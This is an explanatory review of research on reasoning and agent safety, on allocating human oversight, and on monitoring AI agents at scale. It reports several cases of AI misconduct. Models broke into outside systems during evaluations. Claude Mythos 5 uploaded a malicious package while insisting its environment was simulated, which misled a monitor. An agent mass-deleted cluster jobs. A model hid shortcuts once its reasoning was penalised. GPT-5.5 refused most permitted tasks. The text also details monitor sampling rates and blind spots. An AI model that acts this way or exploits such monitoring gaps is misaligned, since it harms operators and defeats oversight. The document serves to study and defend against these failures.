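The harm from a planted instruction or a secret appearing in an agent's reasoning depends on who can read the reasoning and what they want. An attacker who wants to control the agent's final answer gains nothing if a planted instruction appears in the reasoning but doesn't change the answer. But if the model writes out a password while reasoning about whether to reveal it, anyone who can read the reasoning has the password.

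Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the agent can use tools while it thinks, because it can act before it finishes thinking. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models they could call tools while reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning resisted every attempt to trigger an unsafe call when its budget was 100 tokens, but only about 87% of them when its budget was 8,000.

Reasoning can also help a model work out how to do something harmful. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the Qwen3 models' responses to harmful requests with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion) riskier, but it made the mid-sized models safer. Gao and colleagues think the largest model was too eager to help, since it often treated a malicious aim as a reasonable premise and then gave more workable instructions. But they tested only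 one Qwen3 model of that size, so something other than size may explain the result. All 1,128 requests were harmful, so the test can't show whether the mid-sized models judged requests better or just refused more of them.

### When the world doesn't wait

A chatbot's user loses a little time while it thinks, but a robot thinking on a busy pavement may be in somebody's way. In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had eight models steer a simulated robot along 36 city routes, among pedestrians, vehicles and slippery patches. At each step, the model received a camera image and chose whether to move, turn or wait.

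On the most crowded version of the routes, the robot reached its destination about as often when the simulation paused during thinking (91.3%) as when it kept running (94.1%). But collisions rose from 3.3 per trip with the pause to 40.7 without it, and 34.3 of those 40.7 happened while the model was thinking. The instructions also differed slightly, since the researchers told each model whether the simulation would pause.

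Xu and colleagues then raised each model's effort from its default to its highest tested setting, while the simulation kept running as the models thought. The share of completed trips barely changed, from 94.1% to 94.8%, while collisions rose to 62.0 per trip. The extra thinking improved the moves slightly, reducing collisions during movement from 6.4 to 5.9, but collisions during thinking rose from 34.3 to 56.1. Even perfect moves would have prevented only 6.4 collisions per trip, so better choices could not have made up for the 21.8 that the extra delay added.

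The averages hide large differences between models. The middle setting is the default for every model except GPT-5.6 Sol, whose default is the lowest.

| Model | Collisions per trip, lowest effort | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.0 | 29.8 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.8 | 28.2 | 31.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.3 | 18.9 | 64.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.2 | 20.9 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.6 | 33.0 | 81.2 |
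| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 55.2 | 71.0 | 80.5 |
| Inkling | 29.8 | 36.6 | 49.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 37.8 | 78.4 | 90.1 |

No model did best at its highest setting. Five did best at the lowest and three in the middle. As in any stopping problem, further improvement beyond that point was not worth the delay. Claude Sonnet 5 shows the trade-off most clearly. Going from the middle setting to the highest cut its collisions during movement from 8.9 to 1.8, but each decision took 24 seconds instead of 5, and collisions during thinking rose from 12.0 to 44.7. If collisions during thinking increase in proportion to thinking time, the better moves were worth about 4 extra seconds per decision, but the highest setting added 19.

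Most of the collisions were with simulated pedestrians. Real pedestrians would usually walk around a stationary robot, so the counts probably overstate the danger on a real street. The delays also include each company's server response time, which faster hardware would shorten. The simulation's main finding would still hold wherever delay is dangerous.

Training can help an agent choose well in the time it has. Xu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions and elapsed time. With a fixed delay of 3 seconds per decision, the trained model had 2.0 collisions per 100 meters on less crowded routes in maps it had not seen, compared with 17.8 for the same model without this training.

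### Is the decision already made?

Chatbots don't have to deal with traffic, so extra thinking ought to help them more. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested whether a model's reasoning affects its decision to refuse at all. They gave 2,500 harmful requests, and several thousand harmless ones that looked harmful, to four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They used a vote among four classifier programs to determine whether each final answer was a refusal.

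As a language model processes each token, it produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Ri and colleagues began by taking the list for the first token of the reasoning, before the model had written anything meaningful about the request. They fitted a probe, a simple statistical formula, to predict from these numbers whether the model would eventually refuse. They then tested the probe on requests they had not used to fit it.

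The probe scored a request that the model went on to refuse higher than one it went on to answer 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of request. Guessing would be right half the time. Predictions from the first word alone were little better than guessing, so the information was in the model's internal state and not in what it had written. The signal was weak while the model was still reading the request, then rose sharply just before the reasoning began.

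A decision can be predictable and still depend on thought. A teacher may be confident that a good student will get a sum right, but the student still has to do the sum. Ri and colleagues therefore ran a continuation test. For each request they sampled eight chains of reasoning, cut each chain off at several points, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, the score for that cut is

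4q(1 − q).

The score is 1 if the answers split evenly and 0 if they all agree. Choosing each of the eight answers by coin toss would give an average score of 0.875. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2 for every model. A score of 0.19 would correspond to 95% of the answers agreeing.

Even if the answers at each cut agree, they could still change from firm refusal to firm compliance later, so the researchers also looked for reversals within the reasoning. Three other language models labeled each sentence as leaning toward refusal, toward compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of the chains contained at least one swing between refusal and compliance. For each swing, the researchers sampled 100 final answers from just before it and 100 from just after. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of swings made no significant difference. About three-quarters happened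 when at least 95% of the answers already agreed, so the reasoning read as undecided even though the final answer was almost settled. The few swings that mattered nearly always moved the answer in the direction the sentences suggested.

Settling early is efficient only if the early decision is right, and these models often settled on the wrong one. Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of the harmful requests, and GPT-OSS-20B refused 45% of the harmless ones.

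Thinking didn't help the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Turning it on changed a model's usual response to at most 30% of requests. Three of the models became more willing to comply with both kinds of request, and GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both. Forcing the models to keep thinking past their normal stopping point made little further difference.

A reminder to think about safety, placed at the start of the reasoning, had a larger effect, but it also traded one mistake for the other:

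| Model | Complied with harmful requests | With reminder | Refused harmless requests | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 68% | 6% | 14% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 71% | 31% | 21% | 49% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47% | 32% | 39% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27% | 23% | 45% | 49% |

Ri and colleagues tested nine such defenses, six of which retrained the model. None reduced both kinds of mistake in any of the four models. The reminders also made effective changes of mind rarer in most cases, even though they were meant to encourage deliberation.

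GPT-OSS-20B is also among the models that Fu and colleagues found safer at higher effort. Part of that improvement may have come from refusing more requests of any kind, which a count of safe responses can't distinguish from better judgment. The tasks also differed. A model can often settle on a response as soon as it reads a request, but it has more to work out first when it must piece together the aim from scattered parts. Ri and colleagues tested single replies from fairly small models, so their results may not apply to larger models or to agents that discover important facts halfway through a job.

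### Directing thought instead of adding it

If most of a model's safety reasoning doesn't affect the outcome, changing its direction may help more than making it longer. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, tested this on agents that use tools. They built matched tasks with the same tools and workflow, where some looked risky but were permitted, and others looked routine but required something forbidden, which the agent might discover only during the work. GPT-5.5 acted safely in 99.5% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7% of the permitted ones, which suggests it was generally cautious more than good at judging what it was allowed to do.

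The researchers trained a separate 14-billion-parameter model to edit an agent's reasoning just before the agent acts. The editor reads the task, the work so far and the agent's latest thought. It leaves sound thoughts alone, redirects those heading toward something forbidden, and rewrites those that would lead the agent to refuse permitted work. The agent then uses the edited thought to choose its action.

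Across ten combinations of models and agent software, the editor raised completion of the permitted tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safety on the forbidden ones by 5.4. The table compares it with the same editor without the training and with GuardAgent, which writes a program to check the agent's tool calls. Each cell shows the share of permitted tasks completed, then the share of forbidden tasks handled safely.

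| Added step | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7%, 99.5% | 36.6%, 91.2% |
| Untrained editor | 46.7%, 87.6% | 56.4%, 89.7% |
| GuardAgent | 18.2%, 99.9% | 36.4%, 98.9% |
| Trained editor | 57.8%, 99.5% | 58.9%, 95.9% |

The untrained editor also gives the agent a second look at each decision, but it made both agents bolder and less safe. GuardAgent made them safer but didn't increase the amount of permitted work they completed. Only the trained editor improved on the untrained one in both safety and permitted work completed, so what the second look contained mattered more than having one.

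With the trained editor, GPT-5.5's overall safety score fell from 99.4% to 95.5% when Yang and colleagues included ordinary tasks and openly harmful ones. The editor also learned from tasks built much like those in the test, so it may do less well with kinds of harm that its training left out.

Training can also change what a model writes without changing its behavior to match. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Yang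 and colleagues avoided this error by scoring what the agents did with their tools.

### Which tasks repay extra thought?

More thinking is most likely to make an agent safer when the agent knows the rule but has to work out that it applies. For example, it may have to recognize planted instructions, or infer a harmful purpose from signs scattered through a long document. If the rule is vague, the agent can think for a long time without finding out what its designers wanted, so asking somebody would be more useful.

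How long an agent can safely think depends on what can happen while it does. An agent tidying an archive that nobody else is using can spend an extra minute on each folder at little risk. For a robot in a crowd, a developer should first find out how much of the harm happens while the robot is thinking and how much while it is acting. If most of it happens during thinking, the robot should either decide faster or stop somewhere safe before making a slow decision.

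Even when time is plentiful, more thinking makes an agent safer only if the agent considers the right question. An effort setting controls only the number of tokens, so the developer has to use instructions, training or a required check to direct the agent to that question.

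## How should an overseer choose what to review?

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that overseeing an ordinary program mostly means giving it commands, while overseeing an agent mostly means allocating attention. An engineer with one free hour and four hundred proposed actions could choose between reviewing a deletion and a draft report by expected harm alone if either review would catch the problem and both took equally long. Reviews usually differ in how likely they are to catch a problem and how long they take.

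### What a review prevents

Suppose a case has probability p of causing harm L. Without a review, the expected harm is pL. If a review has probability d of detecting the problem in time to prevent the harm, the expected harm falls to pL(1 − d). The review therefore prevents pLd of harm on average, and its value is that amount minus the cost of the reviewer's time.

An overseer with a fixed number of minutes has to take each one from some other case. The useful comparison is therefore the harm prevented per minute,

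pLd / t,

where t is the number of minutes the review takes. The overseer starts with the highest figure and works down the list until time runs out.

Here are five invented cases for an overseer with 40 minutes. Harm is in thousands of dollars.

| Case | p | L | d | t | Harm prevented | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: letter to a customer | 0.3 | 10 | 0.9 | 5 | 2.7 | 0.54 |
| B: change to billing code | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
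| C: deletion of an archive | 0.05 | 400 | 0.8 | 10 | 16 | 1.60 |
| D: payment already sent | 0.6 | 50 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| E: new access rights | 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.9 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 |

An overseer who starts with the cases most likely to be harmful reviews D, A, C and B, which takes 40 minutes and prevents $28,700 of harm on average. If the overseer instead ranks cases by harm prevented per minute, they review C and E, which also takes 40 minutes but prevents $34,000.

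Reviewing D is the worst use of the overseer's time because the money is gone and nobody can get it back, even though D has the highest probability of harm and the highest expected harm, at $30,000. B, C and E each have an expected harm of $20,000, but a minute spent on C prevents about three times as much harm as a minute on B or E.

### The price of a minute

The ranking can fail when cases don't fit neatly into the time available. With 30 minutes, the overseer reviews C, skips E because too little time is left, and reviews A. Together, these reviews prevent $18,700. The overseer could have reviewed C and B in the same time and prevented $26,000.

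This is the knapsack problem again, with minutes as the weight. The ranking is optimal if the overseer can do part of a review for a proportional part of the benefit. If reviews can't be split, the ranking falls short of the best plan by less than the value of the first case that doesn't fit. That shortfall hardly matters when the overseer has hundreds of short reviews, and if there are only a few long ones, a computer can compare all the combinations.

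In the 40-minute plan, the last case reviewed is E, and reviewing it prevents 0.6, or $600, of harm per minute. Time for any new case would have to come from E, so a new case belongs in the plan only if reviewing it would prevent more than $600 of harm per minute.

A minute of review time can be worth far more than the reviewer's wage, depending on what else is waiting for review. Another 25 minutes would be enough to review A and B and prevent a further $12,700 in losses. If a reviewer earns $1 a minute, that time would cost $25, so the company should pay for it.

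A price per minute of review also helps a reviewer decide when to leave a case. Suppose the first five minutes on C give a 60% chance of preventing the harm, and the next five add 20 percentage points. Those next five minutes prevent $4,000 of expected harm, or $800 a minute, which is above the price, so the reviewer should continue. If they added only 10 points, they would prevent $400 a minute, which is below the price, and the reviewer should move on. Several reviewers can use the same price without comparing their lists.

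### Finding out where the AI is unreliable

The ranking assumes that the overseer knows p, but nobody knows it for a new kind of task. Suppose reviewing such a task would prevent either $100 or $900 of harm per minute, and the two are equally likely. The average is $500, which is below the price of $600, so an overseer who follows the ranking will never review this kind of task.

If one day of reviews would settle which figure is right, the overseer should do them anyway. The overseer loses an average of $100 per minute that day, but half the time learns that the task is worth $900 per minute, which is $300 better than the alternative. The average gain is therefore $150 per minute on each later day, which more than makes up for the loss by the end of the second day. An overseer who chooses as if today's reviews were the last makes the same mistake as the myopic policy.

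*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) gives a method for learning where an AI is unreliable while using the review budget. It considers a company that has AI predictions for many tasks, such as how customers would answer each question in a survey. The company can also ask real people, and it wants an accurate average for every question. Each human answer improves the average for that question and shows how well the AI's predictions follow people's answers to it.

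A question's difficulty, A, is the variance in people's answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. With plenty of AI predictions and n human answers, the expected squared error of the average is A/n. If the question has importance w and each human answer costs c, one more answer reduces the weighted error per dollar by about

wA / (cn²).

In the best plan, this figure is the same for every question, just as every reviewer should require the same minimum benefit per minute of review. The number of answers is then proportional to the square root of wA/c, so a question that is four times as difficult gets twice as many answers, other things being equal.

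The company doesn't know A in advance, so the method, TRD-UCB, starts with a few human answers to every question and estimates each A from them. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate, as the slot-machine rule UCB1 does, and uses the total in place of A in the formula. It then buys the next answer for whichever question scores highest. Without the bonus, a difficult question whose first few answers happened to match the AI's predictions would look easy, and the method might neglect it.

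Ye and colleagues prove that the extra error from not knowing A in advance shrinks at least as fast as (ln B)/B², where B is the budget. The best plan's error shrinks only as 1/B, so with a large budget the extra error becomes a negligible share of the total. The proof assumes that answers and predictions stay within known limits and that no question is perfectly predictable. It also uses a different bonus formula from the one in their experiments.

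In a simulation with 100 questions and 2,000 human answers, the expected error under TRD-UCB was 3.4% higher than under a plan that used the true difficulties. Dividing the answers equally among the questions gave an expected error 36.4% higher than that same plan. In that simulation, TRD-UCB could match the accuracy of equal division with up to 22.7% fewer answers.

The savings were much smaller on real data. For 68 survey questions, with GPT-4.1-mini predicting each person's answers, TRD-UCB needed at most 4.5% fewer answers than equal division. With fewer than about 1,650 answers, or 24 per question, equal division was more accurate, mainly because of questions with two possible answers. If the early answers to such a question were identical, the question looked settled, and TRD-UCB moved on while its estimate was still poor. When the researchers made the questions differ more in importance,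 cost and difficulty together, TRD-UCB's errors were up to 40% lower than under equal division.

Rare harms make the problem of early answers worse. If 1% of cases of some kind are harmful, 24 reviews will find no harm 79% of the time. An overseer needs about 300 reviews with no harmful cases to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. TRD-UCB also aims to estimate averages accurately, which doesn't by itself prevent harm. An overseer could use it to estimate p for each kind of task, but would still need L, d and t to decide which cases to review.

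### Checking part of a case

A reviewer can also save time by checking only some parts of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose those parts, using peer review as a test. They divided the assessment of a research paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. An AI scores all ten, a person judges only a few, and a statistical model uses both to predict the average score the paper's reviewers gave it.

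If that model is linear, the benefit of asking a person about one aspect is proportional to

β²V.

Here V is the variance in people's judgments of that aspect that the AI's scores can't predict, and β measures how strongly this unpredictable part affects the overall score. Suppose β is 1 and V is 0.09 for the paper's evidence, while β is 1.5 and V is 0.01 for its clarity. Asking about the evidence is worth 0.09 and asking about clarity is worth about 0.02, even though clarity has the higher β.

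A large gap between the AI's scores and people's is no reason to check the AI's scores. If an AI gives every paper two points too many, the statistical model can subtract two. But if it gives nearly every paper the same score, its scores show almost nothing about which papers are better, so a person has to judge that.

Tan and colleagues tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. On a ten-point scale, predictions from GPT-5-mini's scores alone were off by about 0.70 points. Adding human judgments of three aspects (the evidence for the paper's claims, its originality and its significance) reduced the error to 0.475, slightly less than the 0.481 from human judgments of all ten aspects. Picking the aspects where the AI and people seemed likely to disagree most gave clearly worse predictions. The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper, so a fixed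 checklist of those three would have done just as well.

These results are probably optimistic, because no reviewer took part. The researchers used an AI to extract the human judgments from old reviews, which also supplied the scores the model had to predict. When they took the judgments from one review and the target score from the others, three aspects still gave 88.7% to 94.5% of the improvement from all ten. They didn't test whether checking fewer aspects leads to good decisions or saves reviewers time.

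The rule never selected ethics, because only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed it and so it explained almost none of the variation in scores. A rule learned from past scores would neglect a rare safety problem in an agent's work for the same reason. The ranking by pLd/t can account for such a problem only if somebody enters a large enough L. Tan and colleagues recommend that a person always check certain aspects, such as ethics, safety and privacy, whatever the rule selects. Doing this for ethics added one question per paper and hardly changed the accuracy. They also recommend reviewing a random sample of cases in full, since any AI mistake in an unchecked aspect would otherwise go unnoticed.

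### Which verdicts to pass to a person

Sometimes the overseer has to decide about an agent as a whole. Suppose a company will keep an agent running if 10% of its actions break a minor rule, but suspend it if 20% do. An AI judge can assess each action cheaply but gets one in five wrong, while a person costs more but is always right. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works out which of the judge's verdicts a person should check.

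If the true rate is 20%, half of the actions that the judge flags really break the rule. If it is 10%, only 31% do. Among the actions that the judge clears, the figures are 6% and 3%. Write q₁ for the chance that an action with a given verdict breaks the rule if the overall rate is 20%, and q₀ for the same chance if the rate is 10%. When the rate is really 20%, the average evidence from having a person check the action is

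q₁ ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − q₁) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)).

This comes to 0.080 for a flagged action and 0.014 for a cleared one, so checking a flagged action gives more than five times as much evidence. The difference is larger if the true rate is 10%.

Sometimes, however, an overseer learns more by checking cleared actions than flagged ones. Suppose the judge still missed one violation in five but wrongly flagged only one harmless action in 1,000. Nearly every flagged action would then be a real violation whichever rate was correct, so checking one would reveal little. Checking a cleared action would give several times as much evidence.

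The method, called SCALE, escalates verdicts in descending order of this evidence. If the judge flags 32% of actions and people can check 40%, they check every flagged action and a random 12% of the rest. Checking a random share of a group avoids the knapsack difficulty, because the last group doesn't have to fit completely. SCALE can also send an action to a person without using the judge. It normally stops as soon as the evidence for one of the two rates is strong enough.

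Ham and colleagues simulated this example, setting the cost of collecting each action and of each AI verdict at 1. When a human check cost 10, SCALE cost 36% less than the cheaper of using only people or only the AI, under the same limits on wrong conclusions. Using people alone was just as good as SCALE when a human check cost 2, and using the AI alone was just as good when it cost 50.

These savings depend on the company knowing how often the judge is wrong. If it doesn't, it first needs a sample of actions that both the judge and a person have assessed. If 10% of actions break the rule, finding 30 violations for that sample will take about 300 human checks. SCALE also treats all violations as equally serious. It can help the company decide whether to suspend the agent, but it won't identify the action that would do the most damage.

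### When to interrupt someone

Escalating a case may mean interrupting a person who is busy with another one. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, studied this problem for a program that decides whether to tell someone about a new email. In simplified form, the net value of an alert is

rT − I,

where r is the loss for each minute of delay, T is the number of minutes until the person would have looked anyway, and I is the cost of the interruption. The program can't observe any of these directly. It estimates r from the message's text, and I from signs of what the person is doing, such as calendar entries, conversation in the office and activity at the keyboard.

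For an overseer, delay does harm mainly by lowering d. Suppose the agent has begun deleting the archive in case C, and the reviewer will next look at the queue in half an hour. By then, the chance of preventing the harm will have fallen from 0.8 to 0.5, so waiting loses 0.3 × $20,000, or $6,000.

The reviewer is equally likely to be in the middle of a difficult case, where an interruption would waste eight minutes, or between cases, where it would waste two. An interruption would therefore waste five minutes on average, which costs $3,000 at $600 a minute. Waiting would lose more than that, so the program should send the alert. If d would fall only to 0.7, waiting would lose $2,000, so the program should not interrupt.

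Three cases like that might justify an alert together, even though none does alone. Waiting would cost $6,000 in total, while a single, slightly longer interruption might cost $4,000. Horvitz and colleagues include this kind of bundling in their method but warn that adding the values can exaggerate the benefit if the messages are about the same thing.

Another option is to make the agent pause until somebody has looked. That keeps d from falling, but it delays the agent's work, which can be harmful if the work is urgent.

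### Where the estimates come from

An overseer can estimate p from past reviews of similar cases or from an AI judge. The agent's own confidence is easier to get but can mislead. For example, Claude Mythos 5 lowered its estimate of the probability that its target was real when researchers asked why it was going ahead.

In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared several measures of confidence for an agent that takes a patient's history, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. They wanted to accept the more reliable half of its diagnoses automatically and send the rest to clinicians. The agent was right in 84% of 551 acute cases. When the researchers accepted the half in which the model had given its own words the highest probability, 89.8% of those diagnoses were right. Asking the model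 how confident it was didn't produce a usable cutoff, because it answered 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases.

A third method worked much better. It hid the agent's reasoning and diagnosis, then had the same model rate whether the evidence collected was enough to support a diagnosis. Of the diagnoses it accepted, 98.9% were right. Repeating the whole consultation five times and checking whether the answers agreed did equally well, but took about five times as much computing.

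The method worked better in some settings than in others, so Qiu and colleagues require each hospital to test it on local cases first. A hospital may accept diagnoses automatically only if it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of them are right. For acute abdominal pain, the agent had to run each consultation five times to pass. It failed for a mixture of specialties and for liver cases without scans, so every case in those two groups went to a clinician.

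Estimates of L usually depend on someone's judgment of how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. Records of past losses help least with the largest harms, because those are the rarest. An overseer can estimate d by planting known problems among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch in time. This rate will change, because reviewers miss more when they are tired or have seen too many false alarms.

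Because the ranking multiplies p, L and d, doubling any one of them doubles a case's score. An error matters more when the case is close to the cutoff. In the five-case example, the overseer could underestimate p for C by a factor of almost three and still review C and E. But if the overseer estimated p for E at 0.8% instead of 1%, E would rank below A and B. The overseer would then review C, A and B and prevent $5,300 less.

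Underestimates of p or L are the mistakes that last, because nobody reviews those cases, as with an agent's own checks. Random reviews are one way to find such mistakes sooner, and they may also deter bad behavior.

An overestimate of d can go unnoticed even after someone reviews the case. Suppose the overseer doesn't realize that the payment in case D has already gone out, and sets d at 0.9. D then goes to the top of the list, leaving no time for E, and the overseer reviews the same four cases as someone who ranks by probability alone. The review of D has a 60% chance of finding a bad payment. If it finds one, a manager who counts problems found will think the time was well spent, although the review prevented nothing.

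## What goes wrong when there is too much to review?

An engineer can skim four hundred proposed actions before choosing which to review, but nobody can skim a million, so software has to pick the cases that people see. When serious cases are rare, nearly everything it picks is harmless.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a million records of agents' work include 10 serious cases. A filter catches 90% of the serious cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless records. It flags about 10,000 records, 9 of them serious. At ten minutes each, people would need about 1,670 hours to read them all, and would find one serious case for every 1,100 records.

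If p is the share of records that are serious, d is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is its false alarm rate, then the share of flagged records that are serious is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

When serious cases are very rare, the amount of reading depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate, f. Even a filter that caught all 10 serious cases would flag about 10,000 harmless records. For half of the flagged records to be serious, the false alarm rate would have to be about nine in a million.

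A second filter can get much closer to that. Suppose it is as good as the first and checks only the records the first one flagged. It flags 8 of the 9 serious cases and about 100 of the 10,000 harmless records. People now have 108 records to read, which takes 18 hours, and one in 13 is serious. However, the company misses about one more serious case.

This calculation assumes that the two filters make mistakes independently, so the second is no more likely to flag a harmless record if the first already has. In practice, the same harmless records often trigger both filters. A log from a legitimate security test, for instance, is full of attack commands. If the second filter wrongly flags half of the first one's false alarms, people have about 5,000 records to read, which takes over 800 hours.

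Shared blind spots matter most when the filters run in parallel. Suppose both filters check all million records, and a person reviews any record that either one flags. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 99% of the serious cases, with about 20,000 false alarms. If they always miss the same cases, they catch only 90%, the same as one filter alone.

When filters work one after the other, the first can use little compute and flag more than it should. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a small program screens every conversation with a chatbot and a more accurate one rechecks whatever it flags. This works because a flag from the small program only triggers the second check and doesn't block the user's request.

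Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a filter of this kind. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier approves or blocks its commands in place of the user. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, and is told to block if in doubt. If it would block the command, it reviews the same material again and reasons before it answers.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorized actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
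|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it let through about a tenth of the unauthorized actions that the quick check had stopped. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of such actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

The two checks use the same model and the same text, so there is little reason to expect their mistakes to be independent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A third check that read the same messages could easily make the same mistake.

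### Searching half a billion transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a large search for rare cases in which the company's models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic began the search on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and went through 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500.

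The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar criticized the company for going roughly three months without noticing and doubted that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests ended.

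To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and this search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator. The runs contained a fourth incident, from January.

A second filter would not have helped, because it could only have rechecked what the first one had flagged. If a filter catches 90% of the serious cases it receives, but a fifth of the records never reach it, the search catches 72% of serious cases, however carefully people read what it finds.

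Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. One person working full-time would need about 770 years to read those at ten minutes each, so Claude reviewed them instead. A false alarm rate of even 1% would have left people with 92,000 transcripts to read. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

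The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would do that one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

### Would routine monitoring have caught them?

Even a good monitor will miss problems in traffic it doesn't read. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of a company document, one monitor of Anthropic's internal traffic read a quarter of the consequential actions in common coding tools, but only 0.2% of most other traffic in which a model used tools. rud.is reports that the cybersecurity incidents all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

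If the monitor had picked whole runs at that rate, it would have had a 1.4% chance of reading at least one of the seven runs involved in the four incidents. If it had picked single steps, it would probably have read three or four steps of an 1,800-step run, which might not have been enough to show what the model was doing.

Unmonitored agents also did damage. One deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and people found out only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it. In another case, a setting turned off both the filters for dangerous biology and the log of what they would have flagged for eleven months, affecting about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors.

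Anthropic says it has since extended its monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents. But raising coverage of one kind of traffic from 0.2% to 100% multiplies the false alarms by 500 unless the monitor also improves. At the time of the risk report, filters left researchers about 50 flagged cases a week to read. If a system handles a million harmless records a week, its filters need a combined false alarm rate below 0.005% to keep false alarms under 50.

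Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught three of the incidents if they had read the transcripts. The monitor that reads transcripts after the fact, a language model followed by a second filter, would probably have missed the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and showed the monitor only the commands and their results, it flagged about 50%.

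Hiding the reasoning isn't always better. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model, but probably only because that model wrote about the harm it had done. Its commands alone didn't raise an alarm. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and send people whatever either version flagged. On these results, running both would have caught all three incidents, since the monitor also flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack. But people would have to deal with the false alarms from both versions.

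The auto mode classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic suggests that the internal model's run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow.

The filters that stop the public from using Claude for hacking would have blocked all three runs. But they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. They would therefore block most harmless exercises too, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them in these tests. A monitor's catch rate is useful only alongside its false alarm rate on similar harmless work.

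### A model of a tiring reviewer

The earlier calculation assumed that the people who read the last hundred records make no mistakes. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets tired. A program scores each action that an agent proposes and sends the riskier ones to the reviewer. If the reviewer's ℓth case is dangerous, the probability of catching it is

r(ℓ) = max{0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)},

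where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer judges the first 25 cases perfectly, catches 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th, and catches only one in five from the 65th onward.

The program lets dangerous actions through if it escalates too little, but if it escalates too much, the reviewer wears out and approves them. Turan simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 83 of which needed a person's approval or should have been blocked.

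| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer could tire, escalating everything was worse at every capacity than escalating 64% to 72%, although it would let nothing through if the reviewer never tired.

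This is a simulation on 125 actions, not a study of people. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows from it. He also chose many of the actions because they were hard to judge, and labeled them himself. The totals are high partly because the program was poor at telling safe actions from dangerous ones.

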